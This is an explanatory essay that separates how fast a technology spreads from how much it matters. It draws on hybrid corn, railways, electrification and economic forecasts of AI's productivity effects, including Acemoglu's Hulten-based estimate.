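# How Fast a Technology Spreads and How Much It Matters

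## What do diffusion, capability and significance mean?

The diffusion of a technology is its spread, over time, through the people and organisations that might use it. Sociologists and economists have studied diffusion since the middle of the twentieth century, in cases ranging from seed corn on American farms to new drugs in doctors' practices. They usually draw it as a curve showing what share of possible users has adopted the technology by each year. The significance of a technology is how much it changes things for its users and for everybody else. People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) appeal to both diffusion and significance, and often conflate them.

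Two people can agree that AI will take several decades to spread through the economy and still disagree about how much it matters. One considers it minor, like another wave of office software, while the other compares it to electricity, which also took decades to spread. Their shared forecast is only about speed, so we cannot tell from it which of them is right.

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, and it counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens took the essay to argue that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts will be gradual, and called that inference a non sequitur. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*,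 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave nearly the opposite reading. It interpreted Narayanan's remarks as describing a gradual automation so broad that "even the Industrial Revolution is not a significant enough comparison", though its writer worried about having misunderstood him.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor use four terms to describe how AI moves from the laboratory into the wider economy. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots), that improve what AI can do. *Innovation* is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and *diffusion* is the social process by which adoption rises over time. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for the online journal Jotwell in June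 2026, applies three of the terms to law. Creating the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

A lawyer adopts the tool by starting to use it, but diffusion happens across the whole profession. It may require firms to reorganise and courts to change their rules, which no one lawyer can control. For this reason, Narayanan's slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology* split diffusion into two stages, early adoption and adaptation, and pair each with an example and a kind of evidence.

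| Stage | Narayanan's example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invention: methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
| Innovation: products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a product helps its users |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

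*Capability*, which belongs to the first row, is what a technology can do when somebody tests it or uses it well, whether or not anyone does use it. A benchmark score is evidence of capability and of little else. Narayanan gives the example of AI passing the bar exam, and points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A model may also complete a task in a test but fail at it too often for anyone to depend on it. He calls this the gap between capability and reliability.

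The stages do not follow a strict order. Narayanan describes a loop in which adoption feeds innovation, because some systems improve only by being used in the real world. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. Where this loop matters, slow adoption also slows the growth of capability.

The scheme adapts an older one from *Diffusion of Innovations*, which the rural sociologist Everett Rogers first published in 1962. The third edition (1983) defines diffusion as the communication of an innovation through certain channels over time among the members of a social system. Rogers organises his theory around those four elements of innovation, channels, time and social system. He treats diffusion as a kind of communication in which people pass on and discuss an idea that is new to them and about which they are unsure. Narayanan and Kapoor keep the social system and the passage of time,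 but they put more weight on what has to change inside organisations after people there learn of an innovation.

The two schemes differ most over the word "innovation". *Diffusion of innovations* (Trahan, 2024) summarises Rogers's definition of an innovation as any idea, practice or object that a person or a culture perceives as new. The innovation is the thing that spreads, and it may be centuries old elsewhere. For Narayanan and Kapoor, innovation is the activity of making products, which comes before their spread. In a third usage, from the Open University's course text *Diffusion of innovations*, an invention becomes an innovation largely through its spread. Someone who says that AI innovation is fast could therefore mean that companies ship many products, that there are many new things, or that people are taking them up.

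Rogers also divided adoption into five stages: knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. A person may know of a technology for years, or even decide to adopt it, without ever using it. He sorted adopters by how early they adopt, into "innovators" (the first 2.5%), "early adopters" (the next 13.5%), an "early majority" (the next 34%) and later groups. These are shares of the people who eventually adopt, so they are the same for a technology that reaches every home and one that reaches only a twentieth of them.

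*Diffusion and Adoption of Innovations*, an encyclopedia entry on Rogers's theory, states that an innovation's characteristics, as members of the social system perceive them, determine how fast it is adopted. So, at least until people have tried it, a useless technology that looks exciting can spread faster than a useful one that looks doubtful.

### Deployment and diffusion

*Deployment* is making a capability available to users in a product. This step comes between building the product and people using it, and it causes much of the confusion about AI. A software company can deploy a capability to hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) objects that people who speak of rapid adoption often mean only deployment, and that "deployment is not diffusion". Diffusion is measured by how many people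 use the capability, for how long and for what.

Their example is the "thinking" model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. They report that almost a year after OpenAI put such models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to one on any given day. Use rose dramatically after the company released GPT-5, which chose between quick and slow answers automatically. Few people had used the thinking models even though they had access, which supports the distinction. But a change to the product quickly removed much of the obstacle, so the low figure was little evidence of what users would do with a better design.

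With older technologies the difference was harder to see because deployment was slow. A household that wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computer prices to fall, then for faster connections and websites worth visiting, and it learned as it waited. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that removing this bottleneck has probably sped up diffusion slightly. They think it mostly makes AI's spread feel faster, since people now face the decision to adopt as soon as they hear of a new use.

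The economist Zvi Griliches had met the same problem in his study of hybrid corn, the work that did most to quantify diffusion. Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yields more than the open-pollinated corn that farmers had grown before. Farmers in the American South adopted it years after farmers in Iowa. A hybrid bred for Iowa does badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each region. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, points out that southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids to buy before the middle of the 1940s, so the delay alone did not show that they were backward. He therefore separated the lag in "availability", which depended on seed companies and research stations, from the lag in "acceptance", which depended on farmers.

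### The adoption curve

Griliches collected the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed, year by year, for 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Nearly everywhere the figures traced an S: a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. He fitted to each series a logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P(t) is the level of adoption at time t, and K is the ceiling, where the curve flattens out. The coefficient b is the speed, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later, so a and b together determine the starting date. Strictly, the curve has no start, because it approaches zero without reaching it. Griliches defined the "origin" as the date when an area reached 10% of its ceiling, reasoning that good seed was by then on sale in commercial quantities.

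The curve is S-shaped because growth at any moment is proportional to both the level already reached and the distance left to the ceiling. Growth is therefore slow at first, fastest halfway to the ceiling, and slow again near it. Griliches gave some reasons why seed corn should follow this pattern (seed supply can multiply quickly, while the land planted to corn limits the market). But he called the curve a summary device, to be treated like an average, and did not claim it was a law of nature.

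The speed coefficient converts into years with a little algebra. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

At 10% of the ceiling, P / (K − P) is 1/9, and its natural logarithm is about −2.2. At 90%, the ratio is 9 and its logarithm is about +2.2. The right-hand side must therefore rise by about 4.4. It rises by b each year, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/b years, which is 10 years if b is 0.44 a year and 40 years if b is 0.11. This time does not depend on the starting date or the ceiling.

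Griliches found b = 1.02 for Iowa, which means hybrid corn took a little over four years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling there. It took between eight and nine years in Alabama (b = 0.51) and about thirteen in Tennessee (b = 0.34). Alabama and Tennessee had the same fitted ceiling, 80% of corn acreage. Tennessee reached 10% of that ceiling around 1942 and Alabama only around 1947, yet on the fitted curves they reach 90% of it within a year of each other. "Faster" can therefore mean either starting earlier or having a steeper slope.

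Data from a technology's early spread barely constrain the ceiling. They can show how quickly adoption is growing, but not whether it will stop at 5% of users or at 95%. While adoption (P) is small compared with the ceiling (K), the formula is close to K × e^(a + bt), in which a higher ceiling and an earlier start have the same effect. Griliches worked mostly with transitions that were far along, and even so he estimated each ceiling crudely, by trying values until the plotted points fell on a straight line.

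The curve also depends on what P counts. Griliches counted acres. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) shows that almost no Iowa farmer planted his whole crop with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so counting farmers gives a different curve. The number of farmers who had tried the seed measures breadth of use, and the share of land each planted with it measures intensity. A curve of acreage combines the two, while a curve of people who have ever tried a product leaves out intensity.

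### What the curve leaves out

None of the three parameters measures the gain per use, the benefit a user gets each time. Hybrid seed outyielded the older varieties by roughly 15 to 20%, but nobody could tell from Iowa's values for a, b and K alone whether the figure was 20% or 2%. To explain why b differed between regions, Griliches used separate data on corn yields and acres of corn per farm, and found that farmers changed over faster where the switch promised more profit. So the gain can influence the speed of adoption, b, but nobody can infer the gain from b alone, because b also depends on what farmers believe, how easily they can try the seed and much else.

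A technology can spread faster than another and still matter much less. Suppose one technology saves each user an hour a year and spreads with b = 0.44, while another saves each user 100 hours a year and spreads with b = 0.11. Both are used by 10% of people today and will eventually reach everyone. After ten years, the first has reached 90% of people and the second only 25%. Averaged over the whole population, the first saves 0.9 hours per person a year and the second saves 25. A survey of users would show the first technology far ahead, even though the second was saving almost 30 times as much time.

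The example also separates two senses of "important". *Potential significance* is the change a technology would bring once people fully used it and had adapted to it, which is one hour per person for the minor technology and a hundred for the major one. *Realised impact* is the change it has brought by a given date. After ten years, the minor technology delivers nine-tenths of its potential gain and the major one a quarter. In real cases, the gain per use seldom stays fixed. It often grows as users learn and firms reorganise their work, so realised impact can lag further behind potential significance than the adoption curve suggests.

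Economists have seen this combination of large promise and small results in the statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson noted that AI performance had recently leapt while measured productivity growth had fallen by half or more across the rich countries. They argued that optimism about the technology is consistent with disappointing figures, because the optimism is about its future effects and the figures measure past performance. But a technology that will never matter much also shows small results today, so optimists need evidence of its potential other than the lag in results.

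The two people who agreed that AI will take decades share an estimate of b. They disagree about AI's potential significance, and each needs a separate argument for their view of it.

Speed and significance can combine in four ways, each with at least one plausible example. Hybrid corn spread fast in Iowa and was important, at least for agriculture. Threads, the social network that Meta built on Instagram, spread fast but was minor. Its early growth rivalled ChatGPT's, but Narayanan and Kapoor call it "something of a dud". Electrification spread slowly and was important, and Krugman considers it a good example of radical change with a long-delayed payoff. Cryptocurrency may be slow and minor, if one accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's description of it as a niche that most people can ignore. Its supporters would say it is slow and important, with its payoff still to come.

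## How is the significance of a technology measured?

Adoption curves cannot show that electrification is important and Threads is minor. Economists and historians measure significance in several ways, and their estimates for the same technology can differ by a factor of ten or more. Much of the difference comes from whether they compare the technology with the world before it arrived, the next best alternative, or what people would otherwise have done with the same money and effort.

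### General-purpose technologies

Economists often call an important technology "general-purpose". Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual criteria for the term in their 1995 article *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* A general-purpose technology is pervasive, meaning that most sectors use it. It keeps improving, so its users' costs keep falling. It also makes invention more productive in the sectors that use it, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called "innovational complementarities". *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts such technologies with a better bread oven, which makes bakers more effective but doesn't improve anyone else's methods.

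Innovational complementarities create a feedback loop. For example, better computer chips lead makers of phones and hearing aids to invent new products, and sales of those products pay for better chips. Neither chip makers nor device makers collect the full benefit that their inventions bring to the other, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both to invest too little and too late. On their account, a very important technology can still start slowly.

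The criteria for a general-purpose technology are less useful as a measure, because they sort technologies into two groups without estimating the size of their effects. The group that qualifies can also grow large. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 general-purpose technologies in *Economic Transformations* (2005), from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Because one of the criteria is pervasiveness, calling AI a general-purpose technology assumes that it will spread widely, so the label cannot be used as evidence that it will. *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, avoids this circularity by estimating how many work tasks language models could speed up, which is evidence of potential breadth even if no one yet uses the models for those tasks.

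### Social savings

A technology can be adopted everywhere and still bring little gain. The economic historian Robert Fogel, who estimated the importance of American railways in the 1960s, made this point against historians who had called railways decisive for the country's growth, largely because they were everywhere. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) recounts his argument that if railways had been a perfect substitute for older ways of moving goods, and only a tiny fraction cheaper, they would have taken over the traffic but been worth very little.

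Fogel therefore estimated what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places in 1890 without railways. The extra cost is the *social saving*:

Social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity used after the innovation

If a million people buy something for $8 that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Economists usually express it as a percentage of national income.

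The social saving depends heavily on the alternative. If wagons had been the only other way to move goods, the saving from railways would have exceeded a third of national income. But the United States also had rivers and canals. With those available, Fogel put the saving on farm goods shipped between regions at about 1%. When he extended the estimate to other freight, but not to passengers, the total was at most 4.7% of gross national product. At 4% annual growth, an economy without railways would have reached the same income a little over a year later.

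Heavy use was also a poor guide to which railway lines mattered. The most valuable lines replaced wagons. The main lines carried a large share of the traffic, but they tended to follow routes that already had good canals. In his own study of American railways, Albert Fishlow attributed only 8% of the social saving to the main lines.

Fogel meant his figure as an upper bound, since it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. His critics replied that it leaves out effects on other industries. The retailer Sears, for example, had a 786-page mail-order catalogue by 1897, and it could buy and sell on that scale only because railways delivered quickly and reliably. Paul David suggested that such economies of scale might make the true benefit ten times the social saving, though Leunig points out that David named no industries where this had happened.

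Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, measured a related effect using county-level records from the US Census of Manufactures. They found that manufacturers in most counties produced too little, since an extra dollar of labour or materials would have yielded more than a dollar of output. Markups and difficulty in borrowing can both cause this. Railways gave these counties access to more customers and suppliers, their factories expanded, and the extra output was worth more than the extra inputs. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower, on top of a 2.7% loss from higher transport costs, a figure they take from Fogel. The productivity loss rises to 27% if they also assume that the population would have been smaller because fewer immigrants would have come.

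These estimates all cover the same country in the same year, with the same miles of track, so knowing how far railways had spread does not help in choosing among them.

### What users would give up

Social savings overstate the benefit to users when a price falls sharply, because people start doing things they would not have paid for at the old price. Someone who asks a chatbot fifty legal questions a year would not have taken all fifty to a lawyer, so multiplying them by a lawyer's fee gives far too large a figure. *Consumer surplus* corrects for this by measuring the difference between the most people would have paid for each use and what they paid.

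Leunig calculates the correction for goods whose use doubles each time the price halves. When the price halves, the gain in consumer surplus is 69% of the social saving. When the price falls to a tenth of its original level, the gain is only 26%. The two measures therefore agree fairly well for small improvements but differ greatly for the dramatic inventions that people most want to evaluate.

Free products raise another difficulty because they have no price, and national income largely omits their benefit to users. For *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for money. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, and about $320 to go without social media. Collis and Brynjolfsson later used the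 method to estimate that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, multiplying about 82 million users by an average value of $98 a month. The total would be the same if half as many people valued AI twice as much.

This method values each person's choice separately, assuming that everyone else's behavior stays the same. That can mislead when people use a product mainly because others do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. By the usual measure, TikTok gave these students a large surplus, even though on average they would have preferred that nobody on campus used it.

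### Growth accounting

Economists who study a whole economy usually start from its output. Growth accounting divides the growth of output into parts:

Output growth = (labour's share × growth in hours worked) + (capital's share × growth in capital) + growth in total factor productivity

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. To estimate how much computers contribute to growth, economists separate them from other capital. If computers earned 3% of national income and their stock grew by 20% a year, they would add 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Economists then add any TFP gain in the industry that makes computers.

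Such an account credits the technology with everything that people invested in it. Leunig, following the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, notes that this assumes the money and labour would otherwise have gone unused. This assumption could greatly overstate AI's contribution, because companies are spending heavily on data centres and would have spent at least some of that money on something else.

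Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, used a rougher method. He extended an old trend and credited new technology with the departure from it. American workers produced $53.90 an hour in 2012. If productivity had kept growing at its 1972–96 rate, they would have produced $49.60, so Gordon credited the computer and internet boom of the late 1990s with a gain of 9%. At the faster rate of 1948–72, when industry was still exploiting electricity and the internal combustion engine, they would have produced $83.20. One weakness of this method is that the 1972–96 baseline already includes some of the effect Gordon wants to measure. Computers were in use during those years, and he thinks growth would have been even slower without them.

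The same problem affects attempts to find AI's effect in recent productivity figures. Chad Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), reports that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. If that difference lasted a decade, income per person would be 7% higher. But the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, so AI is unlikely to have been its only initial cause.

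Comparisons between sectors are inconclusive. Syverson finds that sectors using more AI have generally seen a larger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It is more than twice as strong if he leaves out retail, where productivity accelerated with little AI, but he warns against simply dropping a case that doesn't fit. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) also find faster growth in the industries that adopted more AI, but they conclude that adoption explains little of the overall shift.

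Syverson also describes how standard accounts can miss a gain at first, a pattern that he and his co-authors call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesigning its work around AI. The firm's sales fall by 5% while its hours stay the same, so its measured productivity falls. The five have produced something of value, as if they had built a new office, but standard accounts do not record a better-organised firm as an asset. Later the redesign pays off and sales rise. The asset is now an input, but the accounts still leave it out, so they overstate the improvement in productivity. With earlier technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade.

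Poor productivity figures now are therefore weak evidence against AI's potential, but optimists still need evidence for it. Managers' impressions are not reliable evidence. Meyer, Sparks and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that the executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured. The gap could be due to unrecorded benefits or wishful thinking.

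### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's forecast

To forecast a technology's effect before it appears in the statistics, economists often use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In the form that matters here, it is a single multiplication:

Productivity gain ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

If trucking makes up 2% of an economy's costs and a better engine cuts the cost of trucking by 10%, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. Firms will also rearrange their work to take advantage of cheaper trucking. For a small change in an efficient economy, this adds almost nothing to the savings, because each worker and machine was already producing about as much in its current use as it would in the next best one. Fogel's calculation has the same form, but he applied it to a technology that had already spread. A forecaster has to guess both the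 technology's share of costs and how much it will reduce them.

The best-known forecast for AI comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu starts from the estimates by Eloundou and colleagues and concludes that about 20% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In the experiments he uses, AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

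Changing one factor at a time shows how much each matters.

| Case | Share of tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Firms use AI for every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Same tasks, with twice the saving | 4.6% | 28.8% | 1.3% |

If firms used AI for every exposed task, the gain would more than quadruple, although AI had become no better at any of them. If the saving doubled, so would the gain, without a single new user. A low forecast may therefore reflect a low estimate of either adoption or gain per use. (The 2.9% is only an illustration, since it assumes that AI saves as much on tasks where it does not pay as on tasks where it does.)

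Both of Acemoglu's factors are open to challenge. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, and in that field a firm often has to pay for a custom system before it saves anything. A general chatbot costs much less to try. The experiments behind the cost saving used early tools, including the first version of ChatGPT. Acemoglu thinks the experiments may nonetheless overstate the saving, because they tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and check. When he allows for harder tasks, his forecast falls to a little over 0.5%.

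Later forecasts have mostly been higher. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) puts exposure at 40%. Eloundou and colleagues had scored a task 0.5 if AI could do between 50% and 90% of it. Arnon argues that Acemoglu read the score as exactly 50% and so left those tasks out. Arnon also adds the adoption rate as a separate factor and bases its timetable on the spread of earlier technologies. He assumes that the saving on labour costs grows from 25% to 40%, and projects that TFP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

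*Miracle or Myth*, a paper whose abstract appears in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), combines Acemoglu's method with projections of AI adoption and estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's forecast with one that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, which was 1.8 points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments. Even 0.7 points is about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure. Both forecasts use Hulten's theorem, so the gap comes mainly from their different inputs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

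The theorem can overstate or understate a technology's effect. A large saving on one task may achieve little if other tasks hold up the work. *AI Economics* gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for court dates. In an inefficient economy, though, a technology can bring much more than the direct saving, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg show with railways. Arnon also warns that his projections omit new products, changes in quality and any effect of AI on innovation. Those who expect the most from AI usually expect it to speed up research, so they could accept every number in his model and still think the total far too low.

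### Size and speed in definitions of "transformative"

Arnon forecasts a higher *level* of output. Once firms have finished adopting AI, the economy stays larger, but its growth rate returns almost to what it was before. Others call a technology "transformative" only if it changes the growth rate, so two people can disagree about whether AI will be transformative only because they define the word differently.

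Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition sets no deadline. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone thought that people were using the word for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022). "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain in a practically irreversible way, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would do the same across most of life and society, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI that mattered as much as electricity would therefore be transformative by their definition but not by Karnofsky's.

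In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, defines "explosive" growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times its recent pace. At 30% a year, output doubles in less than three years.

The effect of a 30% rise in output on annual growth depends on how long the rise takes. Spread over forty years, it adds 0.7% a year, which is hard to separate from other sources of growth. Over ten years it adds 2.7% a year, enough to roughly double the growth rate of a rich country. It would approach Davidson's threshold for explosive growth only if the whole rise came within about a year. Growth in the industrial revolution was far below that threshold, but its effects were enormous because it continued for so long. By Gordon's figures, British output per person grew by about 0.2% a year in the four centuries before 1700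 and by a little over 1% a year at the start of the twentieth century.

Speed can also matter because people need time to adjust. Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, and that the economy easily absorbed the effects on total employment. He doubts that it could do so if AI added 5 to 10 points a year. A 30% gain over twenty years is about 1.3% a year, which is within the range that economies have managed before. The same gain over four years is nearly 7% a year. A definition based only on size treats these two cases as the same, even though workers have less time to find new jobs in the second.

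Kishtainy cites the economist William Nordhaus, who devised tests for whether the economy is approaching a "singularity" of explosive growth and found most of the conditions far from met. Much of the economy is physical, including services such as haircuts that software cannot provide. Nordhaus published the tests in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are better evidence about the long trend in computing than about the latest systems.

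### What people mean by "trivial"

People who call a technology trivial may mean that each use brings little benefit, that few people will ever use it, or that it is easy to replace. A technology can fit one of these descriptions without fitting all of them. A cochlear implant has few users but transforms their lives. Fogel's imaginary railway, barely cheaper than a canal boat, would have been used everywhere but easy to replace.

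Gordon devised a well-known test of importance in which he asked audiences in 2012 to choose between two options. Under option A, they could keep the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon, along with running water and indoor toilets, but could use nothing invented since. Under option B, they could have everything from the past decade, including Facebook and the iPad, but would have to carry their water in and their waste out. The audiences usually laughed because A was the obvious choice, though Gordon admits that he never tried the test on a room of 15-year-olds.

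The test measures each technology against what people would use without it. Someone who gives up an iPad can still use a laptop, whereas the alternative to an indoor toilet is an outhouse. The result therefore shows that the devices of 2002–12 added little to the computers people already had. It does not show that computing as a whole is minor, or what those devices might lead to later. Paul Krugman replied in *Is Growth Over?* that he had once sympathised with Gordon's view but now thought it "the wrong kind of pessimism". He expected capable machines to raise growth, but worried about who would benefit.

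Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, used his blog The Technium to answer Gordon with photographs of farmhouses in Yunnan, a province in south-western China. The houses had no running water, toilets or grid electricity, but the families in them had social media accounts and mobile phones, which they charged with solar panels. These families appeared to have made the choice that Gordon's audiences laughed at, but a family can buy a phone on its own, whereas running water usually needs pipes that a whole district must pay for. As with Griliches's southern corn farmers, what the families adopted depended partly on what they could get, so the farmhouses are weak evidence about which invention matters more.

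A technology's age also distorts judgements of its significance. The British historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology pay too much attention to inventions when they are new and too little to the things people use. The German army of the Second World War relied on more than a million horses, though it is better known for its rockets and tanks. More people died making the V-2 rocket, one of the most advanced weapons of the war, than were killed by its use. Like Fogel, Edgerton thought historians should compare a technology with the alternatives people had at the time, rather than equate heavy use with importance.

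A technology in heavy use may also attract little attention. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote in *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." One of his examples was the electric motor. An early factory might have had a single engine driving every machine, while the manual for an ordinary car of Weiser's day listed 22 motors, most of which the driver never thought about. Counting headlines would understate the importance of motors today. But people rarely think about paper clips either, so a technology can go unnoticed without being profound.

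## Do important technologies spread faster than minor ones?

Important technologies may spread faster than minor ones because people are quickest to adopt what benefits them most, or more slowly because they require the most rebuilding and retraining. Economic historians have found evidence for both.

### Larger gains and faster adoption

Hybrid corn is the classic example of larger gains speeding up adoption. The seed raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so it added the most where yields were already high. A 15% increase would add 7.5 bushels an acre to a field that had yielded 50, but only 3 to one that had yielded 20. Farmers who grew more acres of corn also gained more in total.

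Griliches found that yield per acre and acres of corn per farm explained much of the variation in how fast hybrid corn spread and in the share of corn land it eventually covered. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted nearly all their corn with hybrid seed. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share levelled off at between 30% and 60%. Yields there were so low and erratic that the seed paid for itself only on better or irrigated land.

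Griliches thought a larger gain speeds adoption partly because it is easier to notice. A farmer who tries new seed on one field can't be sure whether a better harvest came from the seed or the soil. In an ordinary statistical test, the number of trials needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. If their harvests varied equally, a farmer who gained 7.5 bushels would need about a sixth as many trials as one who gained 3.

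Sociologists had explained slow adoption by farmers' education, status and personality. Griliches tried to explain the differences between states with indexes of living standards, but failed. He admitted that poor people usually lived where the corn was poor, so it was hard to tell which had caused the delay. His best evidence against poverty as the explanation came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where hybrids spread slowly although the farmers were not especially poor.

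He also predicted that wherever farmers seemed to have passed up a profit, a closer look would show the profit was smaller than it appeared. This makes his theory hard to refute, because if slow adoption always counts as evidence of a small gain, the link between speed and gain is true by assumption.

Griliches compared places that adopted the same technology, whereas *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) compared twelve technologies in coal, steel, brewing and railways, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. Mansfield assumed that the share of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in any period depends on how many others already have, how profitable it is and how large an investment it requires. This gave him the same S-shaped curve Griliches had used. He fitted it to each innovation and then looked for what explained the differences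 in speed.

Ed Mansfield found that more profitable innovations spread faster and that those needing a larger investment spread more slowly. According to a review by the economist Stan Metcalfe, *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in speed. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation, and much longer for them to adopt it fully. In a later study of 30 railways, Mansfield found that over 70% took more than eight years to switch completely to diesel.

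Nine-tenths is a very good fit, but it comes from only twelve similar cases, mostly machines that large firms bought to do an existing job more cheaply. Profitability also measures gains relative to costs, so a technology with enormous benefits and enormous costs would score low. Metcalfe adds that prices and profits change during diffusion, as makers expand their capacity and improve the product. A technology can therefore become profitable partly because it has spread.

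### The electrification of factories

Electricity offered manufacturers far more than a better mining machine did, but they took about four decades to adopt it. The energy analyst Warren Devine traced this change in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In the steam-powered factories he describes, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory.

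Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Motors at the time usually had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague introduced larger ones in 1885. By 1889, American manufacturers had installed just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about 0.3% of the power that drove their machines. More than a quarter of that horsepower was in printing and publishing, where businesses valued clean and steady power enough to pay for it.

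Most early buyers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Steam usually still cost less for a large plant with no such source of cheap power nearby.

In the middle and late 1890s, manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. They could then shut down one group while the others kept running. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which made the shafts unnecessary. According to History News Network, steam factories had been stacked on many floors around the engine, whereas an electric factory could spread out on one floor, with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Devine considers the extra output per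 worker and per dollar of capital more important than the energy electricity saved.

In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. They had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78% in 1929. Output per hour of work in manufacturing rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades, but it rose by about half in the 1920s.

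Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He adapted Robert Solow's joke about computers, imagining an observer in 1900 who remarked that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Dynamos were not actually everywhere, since only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, and much of the delay in electricity's effect on productivity was a delay in adoption. David argued that factories adopted electricity slowly because of the cost of abandoning buildings and machines that still worked. An owner with a sound steam-powered mill had little reason to replace it, even if he would have chosen electricity for a new one.

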